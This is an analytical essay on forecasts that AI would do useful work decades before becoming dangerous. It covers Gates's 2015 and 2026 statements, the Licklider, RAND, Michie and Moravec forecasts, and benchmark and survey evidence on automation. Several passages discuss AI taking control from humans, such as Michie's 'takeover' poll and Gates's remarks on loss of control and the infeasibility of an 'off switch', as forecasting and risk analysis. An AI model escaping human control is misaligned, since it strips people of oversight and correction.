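# The prediction that machines would do useful work first and become dangerous only decades later

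## The prediction and what it assumes

During a public question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January 2015, a user asked Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates replied, as quoted in Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, that machines would first "do a lot of jobs for us and not be super intelligent", which "should be positive if we manage it well". A few decades after that, he wrote, "the intelligence is strong enough to be a concern".

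In making this prediction, Gates put himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", sided with the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and said he did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Engadget took its headline, *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI*, from that last remark. Crowe (2015), in *Bill Gates*, set the Reddit answer beside a statement from the same week by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's research chief, who "fundamentally" did not think that people would lose control of AI. Both men expected large benefits from the machines of the near future, but they disagreed about what would come afterwards.

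In a staged prediction, machines first do much useful work without being very intelligent, and only later become intelligent enough to be dangerous. The early examples came in two waves, one from about 1960 to 1975, when AI was a young field, and one from about 2014 to 2016, around the time of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The first wave differed in tone, as many of its forecasters, such as the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and the roboticist Hans Moravec, expected machines to match or dominate human thought but did not call them dangerous. Their dates are for when machines would reach that level of ability, and reading them as dates for danger adds a claim these forecasters did not make.

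### Two dates and a gap

Defining two dates makes the prediction easier to test. The work date, W, is the year by which machines do a large share of human work. The danger date, D, is the year by which machines are intelligent enough to threaten human control. The gap, G, is D minus W.

On Reddit, Gates gave only G, "a few decades". W can be estimated from his interview with the journalist Steven Levy, published a week earlier and quoted in the forum post *Bill Gates*. Gates told Levy that AI posed two separate threats. The first was that machines might replace labour faster than societies could adjust. He did not expect this to be a dramatic problem within ten years but thought it could become one within 20 to 30, which puts W between about 2035 and 2045. The second was "the longer-term problem of so-called strong AI", which would control resources and have goals that conflicted with human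 ones. Adding two or three decades to W for G puts D somewhere between 2055 and 2075. Gates did not do this sum himself, and it holds only if he had the same two stages in mind on both occasions.

Gates had been even more relaxed in May 2013, when he said in a television appearance that AI would take "at least five times as long as Ray Kurzweil says", according to Emerj's *All Bill Gates' Artificial Intelligence Quotes*. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, is known for predicting human-level machines by 2029, which was sixteen years away. Taken literally, five times that wait would mean 2093 or later, though Gates presumably didn't intend a precise forecast.

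Both dates are imprecise. "A lot of jobs" could mean a fifth of all work or four fifths, and choosing the lower figure gives an earlier W and a longer gap without any change in events. "Strong enough to be a concern" is also vague. It could mean strong enough to take control from people, or only strong enough that sensible people should start worrying, which would come sooner. Defining D by the threat to human control chooses the stricter meaning.

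### Narrow, general and superintelligent machines

The prediction also depends on a distinction between kinds of machine. Narrow AI, or weak AI, is a system for one task or a small family of tasks, such as a chess program or a spam filter. General AI, also known as AGI or strong AI, performs at least as well as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. The weak-to-strong transition is the passage from narrow or below-human systems to general and then superhuman ones. (The philosopher John Searle used "weak" and "strong" AI in a different sense, to ask whether a programmed computer merely simulates a mind or actually has one.)

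Gates expected machines to take a long time to go from narrow to general intelligence, but very little time to go from general to superhuman. He explained the second step at the Boao Forum, a conference in China, in March 2015. He said evolution has given people a general-purpose learning algorithm, but it runs on an extremely slow computer that has little memory and can send data to other such computers only by talking. According to Emerj, he concluded that machines would be superhuman "almost as soon as that algorithm is implanted in silicon".

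On Gates's account, the few decades pass almost entirely before general AI exists, while machines are still narrow, and hardly any time is left once a general one arrives. He seems to have held this view for years. Fortune (2023) reported that he described artificial general intelligence as software that could learn any task or subject with no practical limit on its memory or speed. Such a system would outclass people from the start. At the time, Gates put it anywhere from a decade to a century away.

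### The four assumptions

The first assumption is that machines will do useful work before they become dangerous. A commenter under *Bill Gates* argued that an AI which cannot compete in the job market "probably isn't a global catastrophic risk". Taking control from people would require planning, persuasion and engineering. Employers pay for all of these skills, so a system capable enough to be dangerous should have been employable some time earlier.

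This is a decent argument, but it shows only that machines could do the work before they threaten anyone, while the assumption requires that they will actually be doing it. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households after its invention, takes time, so a laboratory could be running a dangerous system while most offices carried on as before.

The second assumption is that the machines doing the work are narrow. Design News (2015) reported that in the same Reddit session, Gates expected computer vision, speech understanding and translation to be "very good" within ten years. Robots would do jobs like picking fruit or moving a hospital patient, and people would use them very widely once they could see and move easily. These are separate skills, and a machine that picks fruit need not understand a contract. In a March 2023 essay, republished as SHRM's *The Age of AI has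 Begun*, Gates made a similar case for office work, arguing that many tasks in sales, service and document handling require decisions but not the ability to learn continuously. Companies also have many examples of good and bad work to train a machine on.

If that is right, machines without general intelligence can take over many jobs. Yet in the same passage Gates compared GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT, to having a white-collar worker available for "various tasks". A single system that helps with sales, email and insurance claims is already hard to call "narrow", even if it is much less capable than a person.

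The third assumption is that G lasts decades, and neither of the others supports it. Even if machines are narrow now, a discovery could soon change that. The assumption depends on a separate belief that general intelligence needs discoveries that are still far off. Gates expressed this belief in 2013, when he expected it to be a very long time before machines matched human judgement in many different areas. But his own account of the brain makes the belief harder to defend. If what is missing is one general-purpose learning algorithm, nobody can say with much confidence in which decade someone will discover it.

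The fourth assumption is that danger begins only near D, the point at which machines could threaten human control through their own intelligence. Before then, people can do enormous harm with weaker machines, and those machines can also do harm by malfunctioning. Gates did allow for one early problem in 2015, the loss of jobs. He thought it should be solvable because it amounted to "an embarrassment of riches", as he put it in an interview excerpted in Business Insider's *Bill Gates thinks super machines could eventually become smarter than humans*. He included no other serious harm in the first stage of his Reddit forecast.

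People often make these assumptions together, but evidence for one is rarely evidence for another. Four imagined cases, with invented years, show how one assumption can be true while another is false.

| Imagined course of events | W | D | G | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow machines take over the work, and superintelligence comes a generation later | 2040 | 2070 | 30 years | Nothing |
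| Narrow machines take over the work, and a discovery the next year leads straight to superintelligence | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year | The long gap |
| General machines take over the work and stay near human level for a generation | 2040 | 2070 | 30 years | Narrowness |
| A laboratory builds a superintelligence while most firms work as before, and machines take over the work only later | 2050 | 2040 | −10 years | The order, and with it the long gap |

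W precedes D by thirty years in one of the first two cases and by one year in the other, so showing that useful work comes first doesn't establish how long the gap will be. A gap of several decades does, however, require W to come first. The fourth assumption could fail in any row, for example if a terrorist used one of the narrow machines of 2040 to make a weapon.

### Time and warning

People who accept all four assumptions tend to conclude that there will be warning and time to prepare. On this view, machines will spread through workplaces where everyone can see them, so governments and researchers will know the second stage is coming and still have decades to prepare for it. Waiting does little harm in the meantime, because the machines are narrow and their failures stay small.

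Each part of this depends on a different assumption. The warning depends on useful work coming before danger, the time to act depends on a long gap between the two, and the claim that waiting does little harm depends on the early machines being narrow and not dangerous. The first two rows of the table show that one part can easily hold without another. Someone in 2040 would see the same offices and factories in both cases, and so get the same warning, but would have thirty years to act on it in one case and one year in the other.

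Gates did not conclude that the subject could wait. He told Levy that both problems were "very worthy of study and time", but that he did not want to stop or slow AI because of them. One commenter under *Bill Gates* thought someone would have to persuade him to spend money on a danger that almost certainly would not arrive within ten years. Another replied that the same was true of the worst effects of global warming, and that Gates was already paying for research into carbon-free energy.

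### Gates's later view

Gates has since given up much of the forecast. In July 2023 he wrote that the risks of AI were "real but manageable", a line that *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) contrasts with what he says now. In August 2026 he published an essay of nearly 6,000 words calling for urgent action. He told GeekWire that he used to think of losing control of AI as something to worry about "many years from now", but was no longer convinced of that. According to Gates, people in the industry had long said they would stop and think if AI led to easier bioweapons, easier cyberattacks, emotional dependence on machines, mass job losses or loss of control. He thought the industry was now crossing all of these thresholds. Job losses belong to W and loss of control belongs to D, so he was describing the two stages as arriving at about the same time.

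Part of the reason was programming, his own trade, which he had called a safe career "for now" on Reddit in 2015. In 2026 he looked closely at Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, and found it "in a meaningful sense better than I am", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit*. He had also changed the order in which he expected jobs to go. In 2015 his examples of work for robots were fruit picking and lifting patients. In the new essay, he expects customer support, software engineering and paralegal work to go first, and robots to reach construction and hospitality by the end of the decade, as Pringle (2026) reported in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*.

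He still partly holds to the sequence. In September 2026, according to Osmonbekov, he ranked the "imminent risk" of people misusing AI above the longer-term risk of systems slipping out of human control. In October he still put AI "getting out of control" years away, according to Digital Journal's *Bill Gates warns cyberattacks most imminent AI threat* (2026). But he has dropped the fourth assumption, because he now says that AI can already help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions of people, without superintelligence. The delay in the third assumption has shrunk from "a few decades" to "years", although he has given no figure.

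On 3 December 2026 Gates raised a difficulty that the two-stage picture leaves out. Bragg (2026), in *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality*, reports him saying that the world is coming to rely on AI to guard its financial systems and electrical grids, and that the idea of an "off switch" for such systems is a misconception. Turning them off could cut power to hospitals or disable a country's cyber defences. If so, people lose some control by handing over essential work, however intelligent the machines are, and this loss would begin well before D.

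## The early forecasts and how their dates were reached

Gates never explained where his "few decades" came from, but other people had been forecasting similar gaps since 1960, and some explained how they reached their dates. Four of these forecasts give enough detail to check: an essay by Licklider, a survey of experts at the RAND Corporation, a poll of computer scientists that Donald Michie published, and Moravec's timetable for robots. Instead of W, they give a date for a particular kind of work, such as office jobs or housework, and instead of D, a date for machines of roughly human ability.

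### Licklider's partnership, 1960

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), Licklider wanted people and computers to work on problems together, each doing what the other did badly. At the time, a scientist would hand a fully specified problem to a programmer and collect a long printout days later. Licklider wanted a computer that could answer while the scientist was still thinking the problem through.

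He based his view of what machines could do first on a study of only his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957 he recorded how he spent the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant finding information, calculating, plotting graphs, or teaching an assistant to plot them. Once, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures, and then saw the answer in a few seconds.

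A machine could do the hours of converting without any knowledge of speech. This is quite a good early argument that machines can do a lot of skilled people's work without being very intelligent, although Licklider admitted that his sample was inadequate. He also saw why the machines of 1960 couldn't take over the chores that made up the 85 per cent. The chores came in an unpredictable order, and a computer of the time stopped when it met a case its programmer had not planned for. So a person had to stay involved, setting the goals, thinking of the hypotheses and judging the results, while the computer searched, calculated, simulated and plotted.

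In his second stage, machines would no longer need the person. He thought it "entirely possible" that they would eventually outdo the brain at most of what people consider exclusively human. As evidence he cited a program by Herbert Gelernter that proved geometry theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. He did not argue for this stage at length. He conceded, "to avoid argument with (other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, and then returned to the partnership, which was what interested him.

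The date came from someone else. A study group looking at the US Air Force's future research had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which takes us to 1965, and subtracted:

1980 − 1965 = 15 years

He predicted a gap of fifteen years but immediately added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", so the partnership could end at any time between 1975 and 2465. Almost no outcome could contradict a range that wide. His useful claim was that a long and productive period of cooperation would come before machines could manage alone.

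The first stage arrived roughly on time. Licklider imagined that in ten or fifteen years there would be "thinking centers", each holding the contents of a library and serving many users at once, with fast lines connecting the centres. From 1962 he ran a programme at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency that paid for research on sharing computers in this way, and the agency's network, the ARPANET, began operating in 1969. He deserves credit, perhaps more as a funder than as a forecaster, because he spent government money on making the prediction come true.

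The second stage did not come in 1980. Computers were by then essential to air defence, but they were not doing much military thinking on their own. That distinction is a little vague, because the SAGE air-defence system was already suggesting courses of action to its operators when Licklider wrote. The period in which people and computers made the main intellectual advances together lasted at least into the 2020s, nearly four times as long as his figure of fifteen years.

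### The RAND survey, 1964

Licklider had relied on one group's date. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) tried to collect expert opinion more systematically. Olaf Helmer worked at RAND, a research organisation in California with close ties to the US military, and Theodore Gordon was a consultant there. They asked experts about the next fifty years in six fields: scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

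These forecasts used the Delphi method, which RAND researchers had developed to get a group's judgement without holding a meeting. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone, the organisers send round a summary of everyone's answers, and the experts then answer again. The method avoids meetings because people in them tend to defer to whoever is most eminent or persuasive, and dislike giving up a position they have taken in public.

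Gordon and Helmer ran four rounds, about two months apart. In the first round, they asked each panel to name important developments that might happen. In the second, the experts estimated the probability that each development would arrive in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to calculate the year by which each expert thought there was an even chance of the development. They then took the median of these years and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers. In the third round, they told the panel where the majority stood and asked dissenters for their reasons. In the fourth, they passed on these reasons and asked for dates again.

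The automation panel produced 25 forecasts. Three of them matter most here:

| Development | Median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of office work and services displaces 25 per cent of the workforce | about 1975 | – |
| Widespread automatic decision-making at management level, for industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977 to 1997 |
| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984 to 2000 |

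The panel's chart lists its forecasts in order of their medians. The office forecast falls between automatic tracking of all aircraft (1974) and management decisions (1979), which fits a date of about 1975. If the office forecast is the first stage and the IQ machine is the second, the gap is fifteen years, the same as Licklider's.

This gap is the difference between two medians, and nobody on the panel estimated it directly. The expert with the median forecast for offices may not have had the median forecast for IQ tests. The same two medians could come from a panel in which one expert expected both developments in 1980 and another expected them forty years apart.

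A median of 1990 also means only an even chance by 1990. Gordon and Helmer asked some panels, including this one, for the year by which they were 90 per cent confident as well. For developments due before 2000, the wait until that year was typically about 1.8 times the wait until the even-odds year. The IQ machine was 26 years away in 1964, so the same ratio would give:

1964 + (26 × 1.8) ≈ 2011

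If the panel followed the usual pattern, then, it would have wanted another two decades before it felt fairly sure.

#### A change of question

Before the IQ machine became the panel's second stage, Gordon and Helmer asked in their second questionnaire when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, which is much closer to what people now mean by superintelligence. The median answer was several decades into the twenty-first century, and at least a quarter of the experts answered "never". The science panel, given the same question, grouped such machines with communication by telepathy, as something decades away if it ever came.

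In the third round Gordon and Helmer replaced the question with the one about IQ tests, and the median fell to 1995. In the fourth round they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams, and the median fell to 1990. The dates moved earlier because the question was easier, not because the experts had become decades more optimistic in a few months.

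In the RAND survey, the forecast date for a machine that is good at tests was 1990, fifteen years after the date for office automation. The date for a machine more important than any human mind was well over half a century after office automation, and a large minority of respondents said it would never come. It is therefore a mistake to quote 1990 as the RAND date for dangerous machines.

The experts gave little support for their dates. One argument for expecting the IQ machine early was that researchers would already have solved the general problem of pattern recognition. Solving that problem turned out to be roughly the right precondition, but the experts could not have known how long it would take.

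Few people made these forecasts. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and just over half of those 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke also took part. The automation panel returned an average of 13 or 14 questionnaires per round. Only 15 per cent of its participants answered all four questionnaires, and 42 per cent answered only one. Between rounds the spread of the panel's answers shrank to about 73 per cent of its original width, but Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that some of this may have come from different people answering or from clearer wording. They also regretted asking for exact dates for things that happen gradually, a criticism that applies well to the automation of office work.

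#### What worried the experts

Almost everyone on the automation panel regarded unemployment as a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheavals. Most thought the right measures would prevent the worst of it. They had the most hope for retraining and creating new kinds of jobs. They had the least hope for laws to protect household and service jobs from machines, and considered such laws ineffective and undesirable.

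Gordon and Helmer were gloomier. They thought that only "the very ablest people" might be needed to run an automated economy, and that earning a living could become a privilege. Their list of dangers that called for action included war, the unfair distribution of resources, the social effects of automation, and the misuse of genetics, but not machines taking control. Their worry about machines was entirely about the first stage, as was the first of the two threats that Gates described to Steven Levy half a century later.

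#### What happened

The forecast for 1975 failed. Office computers spread, but they did not displace a quarter of the workforce, and clerical employment kept growing. In the 1980s the economists Hunt and Hunt reviewed thirty years of clerical employment and found that clerical jobs were still "the largest single occupational group in the economy". In 1979 companies used computers for payrolls, stock control and projections, while managers still made most of the decisions. No machine in 1990 could read and answer an ordinary IQ test. Machines could not handle general questions in English, with diagrams, until the language models of the 2020s, about thirty years after the median forecast and more than twenty years after the upper quartile.

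RAND has judged the survey more favorably. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, wrote that many of the predictions came true, including automatic translation, artificial organs and the loss of some jobs to robots. But she checked whether things had happened by 2020, which is a much easier test than whether they happened on time. The science panel had expected automatic translators between 1971 and 1975, and the public did not get free ones until the late 1990s. A staged prediction is mostly about timing, and here the experts were usually decades too early.

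### Michie's poll, 1972

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Michie, a leading AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. They separately estimated how many years it would take for AI to produce significant industrial spin-off and for a computing system to show intelligence at adult human level, and so gave a date for each stage of a two-stage prediction.

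Michie printed the answers as curves on a graph and gave no average date for either stage. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary by a research group that studies AI forecasts, the computer scientists split roughly evenly on the second stage between 20 years (1992), 50 years (2022) and more than 50. Michie's article does not match up each person's answers, so readers cannot tell whether those who expected early spin-off also expected a long wait for human-level machines. AI Impacts also found it unclear whether Michie had run the poll himself.

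His article does explain why somebody in 1972 might expect a gap. He listed seven abilities that even a minimal intelligent system should have:

- forming an internal picture of its surroundings
- using that picture to make plans
- checking its surroundings as it goes, and choosing between branches of the plan
- recovering when a plan fails
- coping with complicated and untidy surroundings
- accepting new goals and working out its own approach to them
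- learning general lessons from past successes and failures

The computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon and back scored well on only the third of these. It didn't need to plan, because its programmers had written a routine for every probable situation. Michie thought a trip to the tobacconist would be much harder for a machine, because it might meet obstacles such as blocked stairs or a locked door. In his view, a machine could do extremely valuable work with hardly any intelligence, as long as people had simplified its world first.

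Researchers had built experimental systems with each of the seven abilities, and some systems had most of them. A program called DENDRAL was already better than postdoctoral chemists at identifying certain compounds. Michie thought that a complete but primitive system was "not very far off", and he treated the further step to near-human performance as a separate matter. Researchers understood the last ability on the list, learning general lessons from experience, the least, and Michie considered it central to intelligence. This is a reasonable argument for a gap, but it doesn't show how long the gap would be. Michie acknowledged that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress and that he could only record samples of opinion.

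The poll also included a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". So close to half of the respondents already took the danger seriously in 1972. Most of the computer scientists also expected success in AI to enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than let it waste away. The two opinions are compatible, since a technology can enrich people's lives for decades and still get out of control later, which is roughly what Gates predicted.

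Michie also described a nearer danger, that city dwellers might come to depend on computer networks that nobody could fully understand or control. A working party had discussed this danger that June at the Villa Serbelloni in Italy.

Industrial spin-off arrived within about a decade. From 1980 the Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to work out which components each customer's computer needed, and other companies soon bought similar "expert systems". The one-third of the group who expected human-level machines in 20 years were wrong. The 50-year group came much closer, as OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, although the first version fell well short of an adult's abilities in many ways. They may have been lucky, because fifty years is a round number that people tend to choose when they think something is possible but have no idea how to do it.

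A larger study came out in the same year as Michie's article. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) used the Delphi method to ask AI specialists about a list of products the research might lead to. For each product they asked for two dates, one for a prototype and one for commercial sale. Neither Michie's poll nor the RAND survey had done this, and the distinction matters for W because new technology takes time to spread. In 1964, someone who expected a clever prototype in 1975 and someone who expected offices full of machines in 1975 might have given the same answer. Firschein and colleagues considered machines still remote from human thought, but thought AI's growing influence on human affairs was reason enough to study its effects.

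### Moravec's robots

Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued since the 1970s that slow computers were the main obstacle to AI. If he was right, one could predict when computers would match the brain without asking experts, by estimating how much computing the brain does and how quickly computers were improving. He did this in his book *Mind Children* (1988).

He started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it fairly well and programmers had written software that did a similar job. The retina sends the brain about a million separate signals, each of which reports something like an edge or a movement at one point in the image. It updates them about ten times a second. From his work on robot vision, Moravec reckoned that a computer needs at least a hundred calculations to produce one such signal. Multiplying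 these together:

1,000,000 signals × 10 times a second × 100 calculations = 1 billion calculations a second

Next he scaled this up to the whole brain. The brain has about 1,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina but takes up about 100,000 times as much space. Counting cells might make the brain look too simple, and measuring its volume might make it look too complex, because the cells of the retina are unusually small and tightly packed. He settled on 10,000 as a compromise:

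1 billion × 10,000 = 10 trillion calculations a second

The last step was to find the year. The computing power a given sum could buy had been doubling every two years, or growing about a thousandfold every twenty. The best supercomputers of 1988 were about a thousand times too slow to match the brain, so closing that gap would take twenty years, until 2008. The computers that ran Moravec's own robots were about a million times too slow, which would take forty years, until 2028. In the book he rounded these dates and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030.

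The date depends only weakly on the guesses in the calculation. If computers double in speed every two years, a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain moves the date by less than seven years. In a 1998 article, Moravec used 100,000 in place of 10,000, which raised his estimate for the brain to 100 trillion. That change alone would have made the date about seven years later, but he still expected cheap enough computers in the 2020s because they were improving faster than he had assumed ten years earlier.

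The method is unreliable if fast hardware is not enough. Moravec assumed that programmers would know what to run on it, or would find out soon after it became cheap. If they need an idea that nobody has had yet, the curve gives the earliest likely date but cannot be used to estimate how long the idea will take.

#### From lizards to people

In his 1999 book *Robot*, and in an article for *Scientific American* the same year, Moravec turned the curve into a timetable with four generations of robots. Each generation would have roughly the computing power of a different animal's brain, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS):

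| Generation | Comparable brain | Computing power | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 3,000 MIPS | 2010 |
| Second | Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | 2020 |
| Third | Monkey | 3 million MIPS | 2030 |
| Fourth | Human | 100 million MIPS | 2040 |

Moravec predicted that the lizard-like robots would be about the size of a person and would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. He expected robots to match people intellectually by 2040 and later surpass them. He thought of them as humanity's children, as the title of his earlier book, *Mind Children*, suggests.

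Moravec's gap of thirty years follows from his figures. The human-level robot needs about 33,000 times as much computing power as the lizard-like one. That is fifteen doublings, which take thirty years at two years each. Unlike the others, Moravec could therefore explain the length of the gap, using the difference between a lizard's brain and a person's and the rate at which computers were improving.

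Computer hardware advanced faster than forecast, but household robots took longer. Supercomputers passed 10 trillion calculations a second by 2002, and by 2017 a video-game graphics card could do the same for less than $1,000, about thirteen years ahead of the schedule in *Mind Children*. Robot vacuum cleaners were on sale from 2002, but in 2010 no person-sized machine could also dust the shelves and take out the rubbish, partly because everyday movement and perception turned out to be harder to program than reasoning. In a later version of the *Scientific American* article, Moravec moved the lizard stage from 2010 to 2020, but households did not have such a robot in 2020 either.

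This delay counts against the central assumption that computing power was the main obstacle. If it were, robots that needed only a lizard's level of computing power should have appeared soon after that much became cheap. Robots had far more available and still could not do the chores. The delay doesn't show that the 2040 date is too early, because machines did not develop abilities in the order of Moravec's animals. Computers could write essays and programs, which no lizard, mouse or monkey can do, before they could reliably tidy a room.

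### What the gaps rested on

| Forecast | First stage | Second stage | Gap | Basis for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider, 1960 | Partnership between people and computers, 1965 | Machines alone do much thinking of military significance, 1980 | 15 years, but perhaps "10 or 500" | An Air Force study group's date, minus the time needed to develop the partnership |
| Gordon and Helmer, 1964 | Automation displaces a quarter of the workforce, about 1975 | A machine scores above 150 on IQ tests, 1990 | 15 years | The difference between two medians of expert opinion |
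| Michie, 1972 poll | Significant industrial spin-off, no single date | Adult human level in 1992, 2022 or later | Unknown | Separate guesses by 67 computer scientists |
| Moravec, 1999 | Lizard-like robots do chores, 2010 | Human-level robots, 2040 | 30 years | Brain sizes and the rate at which computers improve |

Apart from Moravec, none of these forecasters had a theory of how machines would get from the first stage to the second. They dated each stage separately, so errors in either date carried over into the gap between them. When Moravec moved his date for lizard-level robots to 2020, the gap before human-level robots in 2040 fell from thirty years to twenty. The first stage had gone badly, and nobody had discovered anything that would bring human-level robots closer.

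Slow progress on useful machines is a good reason to expect dangerous ones later if both stages depend on the same discoveries. If they depend on different ones, the second stage could arrive on its forecast date, or early, while the first is still late, and anyone counting on the gap to prepare may have less time than they expected. Something like this may have happened to the RAND forecasts. The machine that could answer IQ questions came about thirty years late, and whether it still came after the automation of a quarter of all jobs depends on how one counts the work that machines have taken over.

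## How much work machines have taken over

The size of the RAND panel's error about offices and the work date, W, both depend on what counts as a machine taking over work. In 1900 about two in five American workers worked in farming, and fewer than one in fifty do now. Measured against the jobs of 1900, machines took over a large share of human work generations ago. Few people describe the present that way, because those who left the farms found other jobs, and people now measure automation against those newer jobs. Gates was forecasting from 2015, so the fair test of his forecast is how much of the work people did around then machines do now.

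People confuse three measures of how much work machines have taken over: what a system can do in a test, what people use it for, and how many jobs disappear. Employers may not act on a good test result, and even those who use AI heavily may not cut any jobs. At the end of 2026, test scores are rising very fast, use is widespread but mostly shallow, and job losses are hard to find outside one age group.

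### Whole projects, judged against a professional's work

Many tests of AI consist of short tasks with everything laid out in advance. In 2025 the best models already matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on one well-known set of such tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could do paid jobs from start to finish. Its 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done, came from fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few had taken more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

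The AI agent receives the client's brief and the files the freelancer worked from. Three people compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The judges agreed with one another about 94 per cent of the time.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Many failures were basic. Agents handed in corrupt files, an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes, and drawings of a house that looked different from one view to the next. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a success rate of 41.3 per cent for the company's newest model.

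| System | Date of score | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

A rise this steep does not require the models to have become sixteen times better at anything. Suppose that a project has five parts, that a client rejects the whole if any part is bad, and that the parts succeed or fail independently. An agent that gets each part right 48 per cent of the time then completes 2.5 per cent of projects, and one that gets each part right 84 per cent of the time completes about 42 per cent:

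0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025

0.84⁵ ≈ 0.42

Real projects are messier than this, and a good agent repairs its mistakes. But the calculation explains how models in 2025 could look nearly as good as professionals on short tasks and very poor on whole projects. It also suggests that the automation rate can climb quickly once models become fairly reliable at each part.

### Why 41 per cent of projects is not 41 per cent of labour

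The index covers only 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, the freelance marketplace that supplied most of the projects. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, jobs such as tutoring that involve talking to the client, and jobs such as project management that involve a team. They also left out work whose results take time to show, such as getting a website to rank higher in searches. Nurses, builders, cooks and most managers do little that resembles the projects in the index, so an AI that scored 100 per cent could still be useless for much of their work.

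Even inside the index, the rate counts a $200 project and a $10,000 project equally. Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the projects in 2025, but they were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent of the total value. If Fable 5.2's successes were skewed towards cheaper projects to the same extent, its 41 per cent of projects would be worth about 20 per cent of the money. The skew has probably shrunk as the models have improved, since an agent that completes two projects in five can't be completing only the easiest, but there is no reason to assume it has disappeared.

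People also prepare the brief before an agent starts, by deciding what the client wants, writing it down and gathering the files. In Licklider's partnership between humans and computers, the humans set the goals and judge the results, and people do both in the index as well.

The automation rate doesn't count partial work. If an agent does nine tenths of an animation and a freelancer fixes the rest in an hour, the project counts as a failure. So the index may understate how much labour AI could save when people work with it.

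A client deciding whether to try an agent first can use the rate directly. With a 41.3 per cent chance of success, trying is worth it if the cost of running the agent and checking its work is less than 41.3 per cent of the freelancer's price. For a typical $200 project:

0.413 × $200 ≈ $83

In October 2025 the same calculation gave $5, too little to cover the time needed to check the agent's work. It assumes that the client can recognise bad work and accept a delay if the agent fails, and that cheap and expensive projects are equally likely to succeed. Still, a client with a $200 job often has reason to try an agent now, but had almost none in 2025.

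### What people actually give the machines

Firms have taken up AI quickly. Genre and Parpais (2026), economists at France's central bank, report a survey of about 7,000 firms carried out between late February and early April 2026. Of firms with 20 or more employees, 67 per cent used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The share ranged from 64 per cent of the smallest firms surveyed to 83 per cent of those with at least 1,000 employees.

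These figures count any use at all, including experiments. Firms used it mainly in support functions, and only 31 per cent of the users had already seen productivity gains. Multiplying the two shares gives a less impressive number:

0.67 × 0.31 ≈ 0.21

About a fifth of the firms both used generative AI and thought it had made them more productive. Genre and Parpais concluded that getting lasting improvements from AI is now a bigger difficulty than adopting it.

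The situation in the United States is similar. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption was growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. In surveys, close to half of American workers report using AI, but someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up two emails a week counts as a user just as much as a programmer who delegates most of the day's code.

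Hours of use are a better measure of how much work machines have taken over than the number of users. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, according to an estimate cited in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The share must be higher by now, and because an AI agent can work for days without a person present, hours of human use will increasingly undercount the work machines do.

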